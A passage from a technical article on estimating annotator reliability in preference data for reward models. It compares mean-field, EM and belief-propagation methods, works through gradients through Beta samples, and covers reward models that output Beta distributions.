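Suppose three annotators label four comparisons, and A is the better option in each. Annotator 1 picks A all four times, annotator 2 picks it three times and annotator 3 picks it once. A Beta(2, 1) prior on each annotator's accuracy keeps the arithmetic simple because ψ(2) − ψ(1) = 1, so every vote has a weight of exactly 1 in the first round. The last four columns of the table give the probability that A is truly preferred in each comparison.

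| Comparison | d | Votes of annotators 1, 2, 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Many rounds | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, A, B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | A, A, B | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0 | A, A, A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.5 | A, B, B | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

On comparison 4, the log-odds in round 1 are 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 that A is preferred. B is therefore ahead, because the majority's labels outweigh the reward model. Adding up the probabilities that each annotator's labels are right gives 3.16 expected agreements for annotator 1, 3.41 for annotator 2 and 1.74 for annotator 3. The distributions over their accuracies become Beta(5.16, 1.84), Beta(5.41, 1.59) and Beta(3.74, 3.26), with means of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.53.

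In round 2, the three votes have weights of 1.23, 1.47 and 0.16, so annotator 3's vote now has little effect. The log-odds on comparison 4 are 0.5 + 1.23 − 1.47 − 0.16 = 0.10, which slightly favours A. The mean accuracies then become 0.78, 0.77 and 0.49. Annotator 1's is now higher than annotator 2's, which favours A further, and the probability of A eventually converges to about 0.80.

Four comparisons have only 16 combinations of true preferences, few enough to sum over exactly while averaging over the accuracies. The exact probability for comparison 4 is 0.63, hardly more than the 0.62 from the reward model alone. The updates picked the right answer but gave it too high a probability, as they did for the other three comparisons.

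This happens because the inferred label for a comparison can reinforce itself. Once A is slightly ahead on comparison 4, annotator 1 gets slightly more credit for that comparison than annotator 2. That credit increases the weight of annotator 1's vote on the same comparison, which puts A further ahead. The exact calculation accounts for the fact that annotator 1's better record depends partly on the answer to comparison 4, but a q with independent factors cannot represent that dependence.

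### What the width of the Beta distribution does

The same approximation distorts the weight of a single vote. Given one label from an annotator, the exact log-odds that it is right are Δ + log(m/(1−m)), where m is the mean of the annotator's Beta distribution. The width of that distribution has no effect, so the vote adds log 4 ≈ 1.386 under both Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20). *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) has a similar update, in which the effect of a new label on an item's distribution depends on the worker's reliability only through its mean.

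The mean-field weight is 1.593 for Beta(8, 2) and 1.405 for Beta(80, 20), the same weights that known accuracies of 0.83 and 0.80 would give. The annotator about whom less is known therefore gets more influence, when if anything they should get less. This happens because the weight is the average of log(η/(1−η)) over the Beta distribution. The log-odds rise steeply as η nears 1, so the upper part of a wide distribution raises the average more than the lower part reduces it.

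The prior's width should matter in two other ways. It sets how fast the estimate moves, as in the golden-question example, and how strongly one annotator's errors are correlated. If an annotator with prior Beta(8, 2) is wrong on one pair, the probability of an error on another pair rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Under Beta(80, 20), it rises only to 0.21. So one bad label from a new annotator is a reason to check the rest of their work.

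The mean-field accuracy update makes the posterior too narrow when the labels carry little information. Suppose an annotator with prior Beta(8, 2) labels 20 pairs that nobody else labels and on which the rewards are equal. These labels contain no evidence about the annotator, so the exact posterior is still Beta(8, 2), but the mean-field updates give about Beta(24.7, 5.3). The mean rises from 0.80 to 0.82, and the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.07. Every label adds exactly one to the concentration, however uncertain it is whether the label was right. The moment matching in the Bayesian version of Crowd-BT would leave the distribution at Beta(8, 2). Preference datasets often have one label per pair, so a narrow mean-field posterior may reflect only how many labels an annotator has given.

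### Expectation–maximization

An older method keeps the preference update but replaces each accuracy distribution with a single number. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) used expectation–maximization (EM) to estimate how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the true entry. They called EM a "slow but sure" way to the maximum-likelihood estimates. The expectation step computes the probability of each possible true answer from the current error rates. The maximization step re-estimates the error rates as if those probabilities were observed counts. Their model, now standard for crowdsourced labels, gives each observer a table of error rates with one row for each true answer. With two possible answers and equal error rates for both, the table reduces to one accuracy η.

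Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) added both a classifier and Beta priors in *Learning From Crowds*. They wanted to train a program to recognize cancer from the opinions of several radiologists, without biopsies. Their method has a separate accuracy for malignant and for benign cases. With a single accuracy, the maximization step for an annotator with n labels is

η = (a − 1 + expected agreements) / (a + b − 2 + n),

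the mode of the Beta distribution that the mean-field update would produce. The classifier trains on the inferred probabilities, just as the reward model does above.

Liu, Peng and Ihler (2012) connected the two methods in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*. They approximated the average logarithms in the mean-field update to first order, so that a vote counts for log(η̄/(1−η̄)), where η̄ is the mean of the Beta distribution:

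η̄ = (a + expected agreements) / (a + b + n).

This approximate mean-field update differs from EM only in using the mean where EM uses the mode. The three methods give a vote the following weights:

| Current distribution of η | Mean-field, ψ(a) − ψ(b) | Approximate mean-field, log(a/b) | EM, log((a−1)/(b−1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |
| Beta(8, 2) | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
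| Beta(14, 6) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.43 |

The approximate update gives a single label its exact weight, so it is better here than the full update. It still produces false certainty, since 20 uninformative labels would turn Beta(8, 2) into Beta(24, 6), but the mean stays at 0.80. In experiments, Liu, Peng and Ihler found that the full and approximate updates made about the same number of errors.

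EM overweights votes the most, and it can give a vote infinite weight, which is a problem in practice. If b is 1 and an annotator appears to have agreed with every true answer, the mode is exactly 1. That annotator's vote then outweighs all the others, so the inferred answers match that vote and the estimate stays at 1. Using a prior with both parameters above 1 prevents this, as does using the mean instead of the mode.

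Raykar and colleagues tested whether it helps to learn the classifier and the labelers' accuracies together. They took 2,115 regions from mammograms with biopsy results and simulated two expert radiologists and three who did little better than guess. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random malignant region above a random benign one. On the training data, it was 0.882 after training on majority votes, 0.913 with EM and 0.915 with the biopsy results. In another comparison, estimating the true answers before training the classifier gave 0.884, while doing both at once gave 0.905. This is a reason not to clean a preference dataset before training the reward model, since the reward model helps to show which labels are wrong.

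The simulated radiologists erred exactly as the model assumes. Raykar and colleagues also used real opinions from four radiologists about 75 breast lesions, holding out each lesion in turn. The area under the ROC curve was 0.828 for the classifier trained on majority votes, 0.879 for the one trained with EM and 0.909 for the one trained on biopsy results. EM's gain over majority voting was larger than in the simulation, though 75 lesions is a small sample. Raykar and colleagues also point out that the model treats the radiologists' errors as independent, which is unrealistic because almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer.

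### Belief propagation

Belief propagation is a different variational method that largely avoids using a label as evidence for its own correctness. To weight annotator 1's label on comparison 4, it estimates annotator 1's accuracy only from their labels on the other comparisons, and it infers the true preferences in those comparisons without using annotator 1's labels. It also averages over the whole distribution of the accuracy. It repeats these calculations across annotators and comparisons until the estimates stop changing. The result is exact if the network that links annotators to the comparisons they labelled has no loops. The 20 uninformative labels form such a network, and belief propagation leaves that annotator's accuracy at Beta(8, 2).

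Two simpler methods are belief propagation with extreme priors. Liu, Peng and Ihler proved that belief propagation returns the majority vote if the prior gives everyone the same known accuracy above one half, equivalent to a Beta distribution of infinite concentration. When a and b both shrink to zero, so that everyone is either always right or always wrong, it becomes an algorithm that Karger, Oh and Shah (2013) analyse in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. Liu, Peng and Ihler recommend a prior in between, such as Beta(2, 1), whose mean above one half also breaks the tie between a set of answers and its reverse.

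*Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2017) proves that no method can label a larger fraction of items correctly than belief propagation, provided that each item has enough labels. The theorem applies to very many items assigned to annotators at random. It assumes that the labels follow the one-accuracy model, that mean accuracy exceeds one half and that the algorithm is given the distribution of accuracies. In the paper's experiments, estimating that distribution from the data in two rounds gave nearly the same results as knowing it.

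It is less clear whether belief propagation is worth the extra work. Liu, Peng and Ihler simulated 1,000 items and, in one set of runs, gave half of the annotators an accuracy of 0.9 and had the other half guess. With a Beta(2, 1) prior, approximate mean-field and belief propagation both did about as well as belief propagation given the true distribution. Ok and colleagues repeated the simulation with 200 items and the same prior. In their runs, EM and approximate mean-field had higher error rates than the best achievable, and the gap depended on the number of labels and the mix of annotators.

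Kim and colleagues explain part of the difference with a simulation of 1,000 items and 750 annotators, with three labels per item and four per annotator. They ran the methods 100 times with different random seeds. Mean-field and belief propagation had similar average accuracies, but mean-field did much worse in its worst runs. Its probabilities for the true answers were concentrated near 0 and 1, while those of belief propagation were spread around one half. Mean-field showed the same overconfidence in the worked example, on a smaller scale.

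Mean-field inference and belief propagation performed about equally well on real labels. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 images that 59 crowd workers had sorted into eight classes. They used a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Mean-field recovered 80.9% of the true classes, belief propagation 81.0% and majority vote 77.2%. On new images, the corresponding classifiers were 65.5%, 65.5% and 61.3% accurate. Mean-field is easier to combine with a neural network because the whole procedure maximizes one objective.

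### When the updates fail

With only one label per annotator, good annotators can't be told apart from bad ones, and Ok and colleagues note that majority vote is then optimal. The algorithm of Karger and colleagues overtakes majority vote roughly where (labels per item − 1) × (labels per annotator − 1) exceeds 1/q̄². Here q̄ is the average of (2η − 1)² over the crowd, which is 1 if everyone is always right and 0 if everyone guesses. For the crowd in which half guess and half have an accuracy of 0.9, q̄ is 0.32 and the threshold is about 10, so with five labels per item, each annotator must label at least four items. Belief propagation does at least as well as majority vote on either side of the threshold, but Ok and colleagues observed that its advantage shrinks as the product falls further below the threshold.

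With one label per item, the product is zero, so the threshold cannot be reached however many items each annotator labels. Methods that use labels alone therefore cannot learn accuracies from ordinary preference data. Any information about accuracy has to come through d, from a reward model that generalizes across pairs. If the reward model is confidently wrong, the updates will lower the estimated accuracy of annotators who contradict it. Kim and colleagues faced the same risk with blurred images that their classifier could not classify. They capped the probability that the classifier could contribute to the preference update, and with a low cap the results were no worse than those of methods without a classifier. Capping the size of d would limit a reward model's influence in the same way.

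The starting point matters because the updates can stop at a local maximum. With prior Beta(1, 1), every vote starts with a weight of ψ(1) − ψ(1) = 0, so if the rewards start equal, the updates change nothing, as when every η starts at 0.5 in Crowd-BT. Raykar and colleagues start from the majority vote, as do Liu, Peng and Ihler. Traganitis and Giannakis proved bounds on the errors in the inferred answers and accuracies after each round, but the bounds assume starting values close to the truth, for example from a method based on how often annotators agree.

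A wrong prior does the most harm when one person labels a great deal. Kim and colleagues drew accuracies from Beta(2, 1) and added an annotator who labelled every item at random. Mean-field and belief propagation both did well with the correct prior. As the prior's second parameter was moved away from 1, to values between 0.8 and 1.6, mean-field lost accuracy, while belief propagation lost hardly any. In the runs where mean-field failed, it had estimated that the random annotator was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so it treated hundreds of random labels as strong evidence. Mean-field did poorly even with the correct prior when that prior described a crowd split between people who are almost always right and those who are almost always wrong.

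The mean-field method has often done poorly on real data. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) applied it to 14 sets of human forecasts and scored it by the average of −log of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.69. On one dataset it scored 0.01, against 0.52 for averaging the forecasts. But it did worse than averaging on nine of the 14, and on seven it did worse than always answering 50%, with a score of 1.86 in the worst case. The comparison somewhat favors averaging, which can use the forecasters' stated probabilities, while the mean-field method is built for yes-or-no answers. Still, a score above 0.69 requires confident mistakes, which one would expect from a method that uses its own conclusions as evidence.

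Li (2019) reports in *Truth Inference at Scale* that most such models also do worse than majority vote on datasets with at least five labels per item and mostly good workers. They had beaten simple baselines only with three or fewer labels per item or with many unreliable workers. This is consistent with the optimality theorem because real annotators violate its assumptions by finding some items harder than others and making the same mistakes as each other. Only Li's own method, a Bayesian model with conjugate priors, beat majority vote by a statistically significant margin. Inferring accuracies may therefore gain little or even do harm on preference data with five careful votes on every pair. The case for it is stronger when there are few votes per pair and annotators vary widely in quality.

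## Computing gradients through samples from a Beta distribution

The alternating updates work because every average they use has a formula in digamma functions. A neural reward model instead learns by gradient steps on small batches of labels, and it is convenient to train the accuracies the same way. Each annotator's a_k and b_k then become trainable parameters, like the network's weights, and training requires the derivative of the evidence lower bound with respect to them. One form of the bound gives this derivative directly, but a tighter form requires samples of η, and so a way to differentiate a random sample with respect to the parameters of its distribution.

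### Two forms of the bound

Suppose each pair has one label. The first form keeps the label's correctness as a hidden variable, which q sets to "correct" with probability w. The label then contributes

w[ψ(a) − ψ(a+b) + log σ(Δ)] + (1−w)[ψ(b) − ψ(a+b) + log σ(−Δ)] − w log w − (1−w) log(1−w)

to the bound, and one can differentiate every term. The second form adds up the two cases before taking the logarithm, so the label contributes

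E[log(ησ(Δ) + (1−η)σ(−Δ))],

where the average runs over draws of η from Beta(a, b).

For any given Beta distribution, the second form is at least as high as the first because it does not require correctness and accuracy to be independent under q. In the earlier example with a single label and equal rewards, the second form eliminates the gap of 0.049 caused by the independence assumption. It also removes the false narrowing that 20 uninformative labels produced under the mean-field updates.

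The second average has no simple formula. *Users as Annotators* (2025) fits a Beta distribution to the reliability of a population of users, and suggests numerical integration or random sampling for a similar problem. Numerical integration is easy with one label per pair, because η is a single number between 0 and 1. But if five people vote on the same pair and share one true preference, the average is over five accuracies at once, and a grid with 20 points for each would have 3.2 million points. Sampling works in both cases and fits into ordinary training code.

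Using the mean of the Beta distribution instead of a sample would be even simpler, but the likelihood would then depend only on the mean. Only the prior would influence the concentration, so the distribution would not narrow however many labels the annotator gave. With samples, a wide distribution lowers the average log-likelihood because the logarithm is concave, so the distribution narrows as informative labels accumulate. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating a single value of η for each annotator, so they have no width to learn.

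### Reparameterizing a Gaussian

The task is to find the derivative of an average, E[f(x)], with respect to a parameter of the distribution of x. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, one can draw noise ε from a standard Gaussian and set x = μ + sε. The noise doesn't depend on μ or s, so the derivative can move inside the average. The derivative of x is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to s, so by the chain rule the corresponding derivatives of E[f(x)] are E[f′(x)] and E[f′(x)ε].

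If f(x) = x², for example, the average is μ² + s², and the two formulas correctly give its derivatives, 2μ and 2s. The training code draws one or a few values of ε and uses the resulting gradient, which is noisy but correct on average. Machine-learning researchers call this the reparameterization trick. The method is much older than that name, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists several other names for it from operations research, including "pathwise derivative".

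A similar method works for any continuous variable. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability of a draw below x. If u is uniform between 0 and 1, then x = F⁻¹(u) has the required distribution. For most Beta distributions, however, neither F⁻¹ nor its derivative has a simple formula.

### Implicit reparameterization

One can find the sample's derivative without inverting F. Hold u fixed and let the parameter a change. The sample x must then move so that F(x; a, b) stays equal to u. Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives

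∂F/∂a + q(x) dx/da = 0, so dx/da = −(∂F/∂a) / q(x),

where q(x), the density, is the derivative of F with respect to x. The same formula holds for b. Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, and Jankowiak and Obermeyer (2018), in *Pathwise Derivatives Beyond the Reparameterization Trick*, both used it to train models with Beta variables. Any sampler can supply x, so the samples stay exact, and numerical error affects only the derivative. Approximating F⁻¹ would distort the samples as well, as Jankowiak and Obermeyer point out.

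Beta(a, 1) is simple enough to check by both routes. Its distribution function is x^a and its density is a x^(a−1), so the implicit formula gives

dx/da = −x^a log(x) / (a x^(a−1)) = −x log(x)/a.

The inverse is also simple here, x = u^(1/a), and its derivative with respect to a is −x log(u)/a². Since log u = a log x, the two results agree. The function f(x) = log x provides a further test. Its slope is 1/x, so each sample contributes −log(x)/a to the gradient. The average of log x under Beta(a, 1) is −1/a, so the average gradient is 1/a², which equals the derivative of −1/a.

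The implicit formula becomes useful with Beta(a, 2), whose distribution function is (a+1)x^a − a x^(a+1). In general one cannot solve this for x, but differentiating it is easy:

dx/da = −x[(1−x) + (a+1−ax) log x] / [a(a+1)(1−x)].

For a draw of 0.8 from Beta(8, 2), the derivative of the draw with respect to a is 0.021. Averaged over all draws, this derivative must equal the derivative of the mean, a/(a+b), with respect to a, which is b/(a+b)² = 0.02. Figurnov and colleagues recommend this kind of check for testing an implementation.

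### A Beta sample as a ratio of Gamma samples

When neither parameter is a whole number, ∂F/∂a itself requires numerical work. Figurnov and colleagues reduce the problem to the Gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers. If g₁ comes from Gamma(a, 1) and g₂ from Gamma(b, 1), then

η = g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

follows Beta(a, b). They obtain the derivative of each Gamma sample by applying automatic differentiation to the code that evaluates the Gamma distribution function, at roughly twice the cost of evaluating the function alone. The chain rule does the rest, since dη/da = (dg₁/da)(1−η)/(g₁+g₂).

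This derivative depends on the total g₁ + g₂ as well as on η, so two draws with the same η can have different derivatives. Jankowiak and Obermeyer avoid this extra noise by approximating the derivative of the Beta distribution function directly. For a given η, the Gamma-based derivatives average to the direct derivative. Both methods are therefore unbiased apart from numerical error, but the Gamma ratio has higher variance.

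Both methods are available in standard machine-learning libraries. TensorFlow uses the method of Figurnov and colleagues. In PyTorch, *Source code for torch.distributions.beta* treats a Beta variable as a Dirichlet variable with two components, and *Source code for torch.distributions.dirichlet* computes the gradient directly from the drawn sample.

### The score-function estimator

One can also leave the sample alone and differentiate its probability:

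∂E[f(η)]/∂a = E[f(η) × ∂log q(η)/∂a].

For a Beta distribution, the last factor is log η − ψ(a) + ψ(a+b). This score-function estimator is unbiased and does not require the derivative of f, so it also works when f has jumps or when the samples are discrete. Its drawback is high variance, which *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) attributes to the estimator using only the value of f and ignoring how f changes nearby.

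For example, with Beta(a, 1) and f(x) = log x, the implicit gradient has variance 1/a⁴ and the score-function gradient has variance 13/a⁴, so the score-function gradient needs 13 times as many samples for the same precision. Subtracting a constant from f can reduce the score-function gradient's variance without changing its average, but even the best constant only lowers the variance to 4/a⁴.

Implicit reparameterization and the plain score-function estimator differ most when a label is uninformative because the pair has equal rewards. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to η is then zero, so implicit reparameterization gives a zero gradient for every draw. The score-function estimator instead multiplies log 0.5 by a random factor. Under Beta(8, 2), the resulting noise has a standard deviation of 0.12 in the gradient for a and 0.51 in that for b. Subtracting log 0.5 from the log-likelihood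 would remove this noise, but the right constant to subtract differs from label to label.

### Replacing the Beta distribution

Another option is to choose a distribution that is easier to differentiate. The Kumaraswamy distribution also has two positive parameters and covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its density is ab x^(a−1)(1−x^a)^(b−1), and one can draw from it with

x = (1 − u^(1/b))^(1/a).

The Kumaraswamy distribution coincides with the Beta distribution when a or b is 1, and *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders* (2016) notes that a formula closely approximates its divergence from a Beta prior. However, its parameters can't be interpreted as counts the way a Beta distribution's can. Kumaraswamy(8, 2) has a mean of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for Beta(8, 2).

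Wasserman and Mateos (2024), in *Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution*, found that the standard software for this distribution fails at extreme parameter values. When b was about 17 million, PyTorch's version returned exactly 0 for about 39% of draws, because 1 − u^(1/b) rounded to zero. They corrected this by working with logarithms. Values of b that large are unlikely for annotators who give a few hundred labels each.

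Wasserman and Mateos also compared the corrected version with the Beta distribution. Beta sampling was nearly ten times slower, and the Beta models did significantly worse both at choosing among 10,000 options with unknown success rates and at predicting missing links in three citation networks. They see this as evidence for explicit reparameterization, but the explicit and implicit formulas give the same derivative for a single variable, so the implicit method itself can't be the cause. The cause might be the noise of the Gamma ratio, or it might be the function that kept a and b positive, since they report that the Beta results varied considerably with the choice of function.

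A sample is even easier to differentiate when it is a Gaussian variable passed through the logistic function, η = σ(μ + sε). Its derivatives are η(1−η) with respect to μ and εη(1−η) with respect to s. The density always falls to zero at both ends, so this distribution cannot represent beliefs like Beta(8, 0.5), whose density is highest at an accuracy of 1. Its divergence from a Beta prior also has to be estimated from samples. Using a Gaussian prior on the log-odds of η instead avoids this estimation. A Gaussian with mean 1.59 and standard deviation 0.88 matches the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds under Beta(8, 2).

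| Method | Bias of the gradient | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | None | Highest | Needs only the density |
| Beta as a Gamma ratio | Numerical error only | Low, with some added noise | Two Gamma draws and their derivatives |
| Direct Beta derivative | Numerical error only | Low | Special approximations, built into PyTorch |
| Kumaraswamy | None, but for a different distribution | Low | One uniform draw |
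| Gaussian through logistic | None, but for a different distribution | Low | One Gaussian draw; sampled divergence from a Beta prior |

### What accurate gradients gain

Figurnov and colleagues measured accuracy and speed on the Gamma distribution. In single precision, their derivatives had an average error of 0.0000023 and took 19 nanoseconds each. Jankowiak and Obermeyer's approximation had an error of 0.000041 and took 90 nanoseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the time it takes to run a language model on two answers.

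They then trained topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics with a Dirichlet distribution over the proportions. The main competing method, rejection-sampling variational inference (RSVI), differentiates part of the sampling procedure and uses a score-function term for the rest. Increasing its setting B shrinks that term but requires more computation. The scores below are perplexities on posts to online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) and news stories (RCV1). Lower perplexity means better predictions of the words.

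| Training method | 20 Newsgroups | RCV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reparameterization | 876 | 896 |
| RSVI, B = 1 | 1066 | 1505 |
| RSVI, B = 5 | 968 | 1075 |
| RSVI, B = 20 | 865 | 907 |
| Logistic-normal in place of Dirichlet | 875 | 951 |

Noisy gradients thus hurt results, but reducing noise that was already low made little difference. In image models with Beta variables, test losses ranged from about 88 to 132, and RSVI with B = 20 came within 0.6 of implicit reparameterization in every setting. Jankowiak and Obermeyer similarly found that their gradient estimator had lower variance than RSVI on a test function, but that the two gave nearly identical training curves on a model of face images.

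In *Soft Actor-Critic with Beta Policy via Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, Della Libera (2024) trained simulated robots whose actions were sampled from Beta distributions and compared the two ways of differentiating through those samples. The differences in results looked like chance, although Della Libera had expected the more accurate derivatives of Figurnov and colleagues to speed up learning. The average final returns were 5,068 and 5,456 on one task and equal on another.

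*Hierarchical Indian Buffet Neural Networks for Bayesian Continual Learning* (Kessler, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) uses implicit reparameterization for the Beta variables in a model that learns how many neurons a network needs. The model also has an on–off variable for each neuron, which the paper replaces with a continuous approximation to make it differentiable. A label's correctness needs no such approximation because we can sum over its two possible values.

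### One training step

The following step updates the reward model and the accuracies together. The function softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x) is always positive, and logaddexp(x, y) computes log(e^x + e^y) without overflow.

```
Given: reward model r with weights θ
       prior Beta(a0, b0)
       n[k], the number of labels from annotator k in the whole dataset
       unconstrained numbers s[k] and t[k], set so that a = a0 and b = b0

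For each label in a minibatch, given by annotator k:
    a = softplus(s[k]) + 0.001
    b = softplus(t[k]) + 0.001
    Δ = r(option the label calls better) − r(other option)

    draw g1 from Gamma(a, 1) and g2 from Gamma(b, 1), differentiably
    log_right = log(g1) − log(g1 + g2)          # log η
    log_wrong = log(g2) − log(g1 + g2)          # log(1 − η)

    fit   = logaddexp(log_right + log σ(Δ), log_wrong + log σ(−Δ))
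    prior = KL(Beta(a, b) ‖ Beta(a0, b0)) / n[k]
    loss  = prior − fit

Average the losses over the minibatch.
Backpropagate and update θ, s and t.
```

Suppose the model contradicts a label by a margin of 4, the annotator's distribution is Beta(8, 2) and the draw is η = 0.8. The label has probability 0.21, and the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to η is −4.57. Multiplying this slope by the derivative of the draw with respect to a, 0.021, gives a gradient of −0.097 for a, so the step lowers the annotator's estimated accuracy. The gradient for the reward difference is 0.05 in the direction of the label. About 2% of draws from Beta(8, 2) fall below one half, and each of these moves the reward difference away from the label, which adds noise without changing the average gradient.

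The full bound contains each annotator's divergence once, however many labels they gave. Dividing it by n[k] spreads it over those labels, so that the minibatch gradient is correct on average. Adding the whole divergence to a minibatch's average loss is an easy mistake. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, it gives the prior 10,000 times its proper weight, so an annotator's 100 labels count as a hundredth of one label.

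Figurnov and colleagues deliberately raised the weight from 0 to 1 during training of their image models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also trains with a weighted bound, but puts the Beta distribution on the preference probability. When the distribution is on annotator accuracies, a low initial weight is risky because the prior distinguishes the rewards from their reversal. Starting every a and b at the prior's values at least makes the rewards follow the labels at first.

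It also helps to compute the divergence exactly. Between two Beta distributions it is

log B(a₀, b₀) − log B(a, b) + (a−a₀)ψ(a) + (b−b₀)ψ(b) + (a₀+b₀−a−b)ψ(a+b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that normalizes the density. In the topic models on 20 Newsgroups, estimating the divergence from samples raised perplexity by 80 points. Figurnov and colleagues suggest checking that the computed value never falls below zero.

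**Keeping the parameters in range.** Figurnov and colleagues used softplus and limited a and b to between 0.001 and 1,000. The upper limit may be too low for an AI model that labels tens of thousands of pairs. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has a network output the mean and the concentration separately, then multiplies them to get a. It uses softplus and a small minimum for the concentration. Della Libera used exponentials, which worked better than softplus on the task where both were tried. But the exponentials required limits on the logarithms, and a run without them broke down after about 400,000 of its million steps.

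If b is below 1, the density of η rises without bound near 1, and many draws are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1. In single precision, this happens to about 23% of draws from Beta(8, 0.1). The logarithm of 1 − η is then infinite, and the gradient can become undefined. When a is below 1, the same can happen at 0, and R Documentation's *tfd_beta* advises rounding zeros up to the smallest positive number before computing a density. Della Libera kept all samples at least 10⁻⁷ away from both ends.

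The training step above largely avoids the problem at 1 by computing log(1−η) from g₂ instead of subtracting η from 1. Another option is to keep a and b above 1, as Della Libera did. Removing that restriction gave worse results on the one task where Della Libera tested it. With a Beta(8, 2) prior, the restriction should have little effect, since an annotator's a and b are unlikely to fall that low. It would matter with a prior such as Beta(2, 0.5), under which many annotators are almost never wrong.

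## Reward models that output a Beta distribution

The training step above keeps two numbers for each annotator, which works because each annotator gives many labels. But each pair of answers has its own preference probability z, and most training pairs have only one label. Answers that a policy writes later have none, so fitting a separate Beta distribution to each training pair would not help with new pairs. Amortized inference instead trains one network to output a Beta distribution over z for any pair.

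### Two scores for each answer

Variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), the method of *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, is meant for reward models that have to serve users with different preferences. The network's prompt contains a few example comparisons, called demonstrations, which illustrate what one user prefers. The network then reads an answer and outputs two numbers, a utility u and a confidence score s. For answers A and B, these give

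mean μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and concentration τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

and the distribution over z is Beta(μτ, (1−μ)τ). With a utility difference of 1 and confidence scores of 2 and 3, the mean is 0.73, the concentration is 6.2 and the distribution is Beta(4.5, 1.7). The mean is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability with u as the reward. What ICRM adds is the concentration.

For a pair labelled in favour of A, training minimizes

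loss = −[ψ(μτ) − ψ(τ)] + (λ/N) KL(Beta(μτ, (1−μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)),

where N is the number of demonstrations. The first term is the average of −log z, which is small when the distribution puts most of its weight near 1. The second penalizes departures from a uniform prior. Both have closed forms, so this loss doesn't need the samples and sample derivatives of the previous section. When λ/N is 1, it is the negative of the evidence lower bound.

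Joo, Chung and Seo developed this weighted loss for image classifiers in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (2020). They wanted a prior weak enough for a single label to outweigh, because most training images are unique and so have only one label each. But a weak prior such as Beta(0.01, 0.01) pulls the network's outputs towards zero, where the derivative of the digamma function exceeds 10,000 and training becomes unstable. They therefore kept the uniform prior and gave the divergence a weight below 1.

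### The best output for a single label

Suppose the only evidence about a pair is one label for A, and N is 1. The table gives the loss for four possible outputs.

| Output | Mean | Average of −log z | Divergence from uniform | Loss, λ = 1 | Loss, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.19 | **0.69** | 0.52 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.32 |
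| Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 0.09 | 1.49 | 1.58 | **0.24** |

The two losses in bold are the lowest that any Beta distribution can reach. Dividing the loss by λ gives the average of log q(z) − log z^(1/λ) over draws from the output distribution q. Up to a constant, this is the divergence of q from a distribution with density proportional to z^(1/λ). That distribution is Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1), and the divergence is zero when q equals it. The ICRM paper proves the same result for any Beta prior.

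With λ = 1, the best output is Beta(2, 1), the exact posterior after one label, with mean 2/3. With λ = 0.1, it is Beta(11, 1), with mean 11/12 and concentration 12, as if the annotator had given the same answer ten times. Exact Bayesian updating from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior would give Beta(1.1, 0.1), which has the same mean but a concentration of only 1.2. Joo and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the trained parameters by λ to recover the posterior.

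For an isolated label, the concentration depends only on the prior and λ. The loss includes neither the annotator's identity nor an accuracy η, so a label from an annotator who is right 55% of the time leads to the same Beta(11, 1) as a label from one who is right 95% of the time.

Dividing λ by N also artificially raises the target concentration as the number of demonstrations grows. With λ = 0.1 and 16 demonstrations, the best output is Beta(161, 1), which has a concentration of 162. The target would be the same if the demonstrations contradicted each other or were irrelevant to the pair, so the network can learn to produce a high concentration by counting them.

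The ICRM paper also presents the theorem as a guarantee against reward over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. The theorem shows that the mean stays below 1, so utility differences are finite. With λ = 0.1 and one demonstration, the best difference is log 11, or about 2.4. But a policy can still exploit a reward model that ranks two answers in the wrong order, even if their utilities differ only slightly.

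### Agreement and conflict among similar pairs

Evidence about reliability could still come from other pairs. If the network treats a group of pairs as alike, it has to give them all roughly the same output, and that output has to fit labels that may agree or conflict. Suppose a share p of the labels favours the option that corresponds to A. The same derivation then gives the best output as

Beta(1 + p/λ, 1 + (1−p)/λ).

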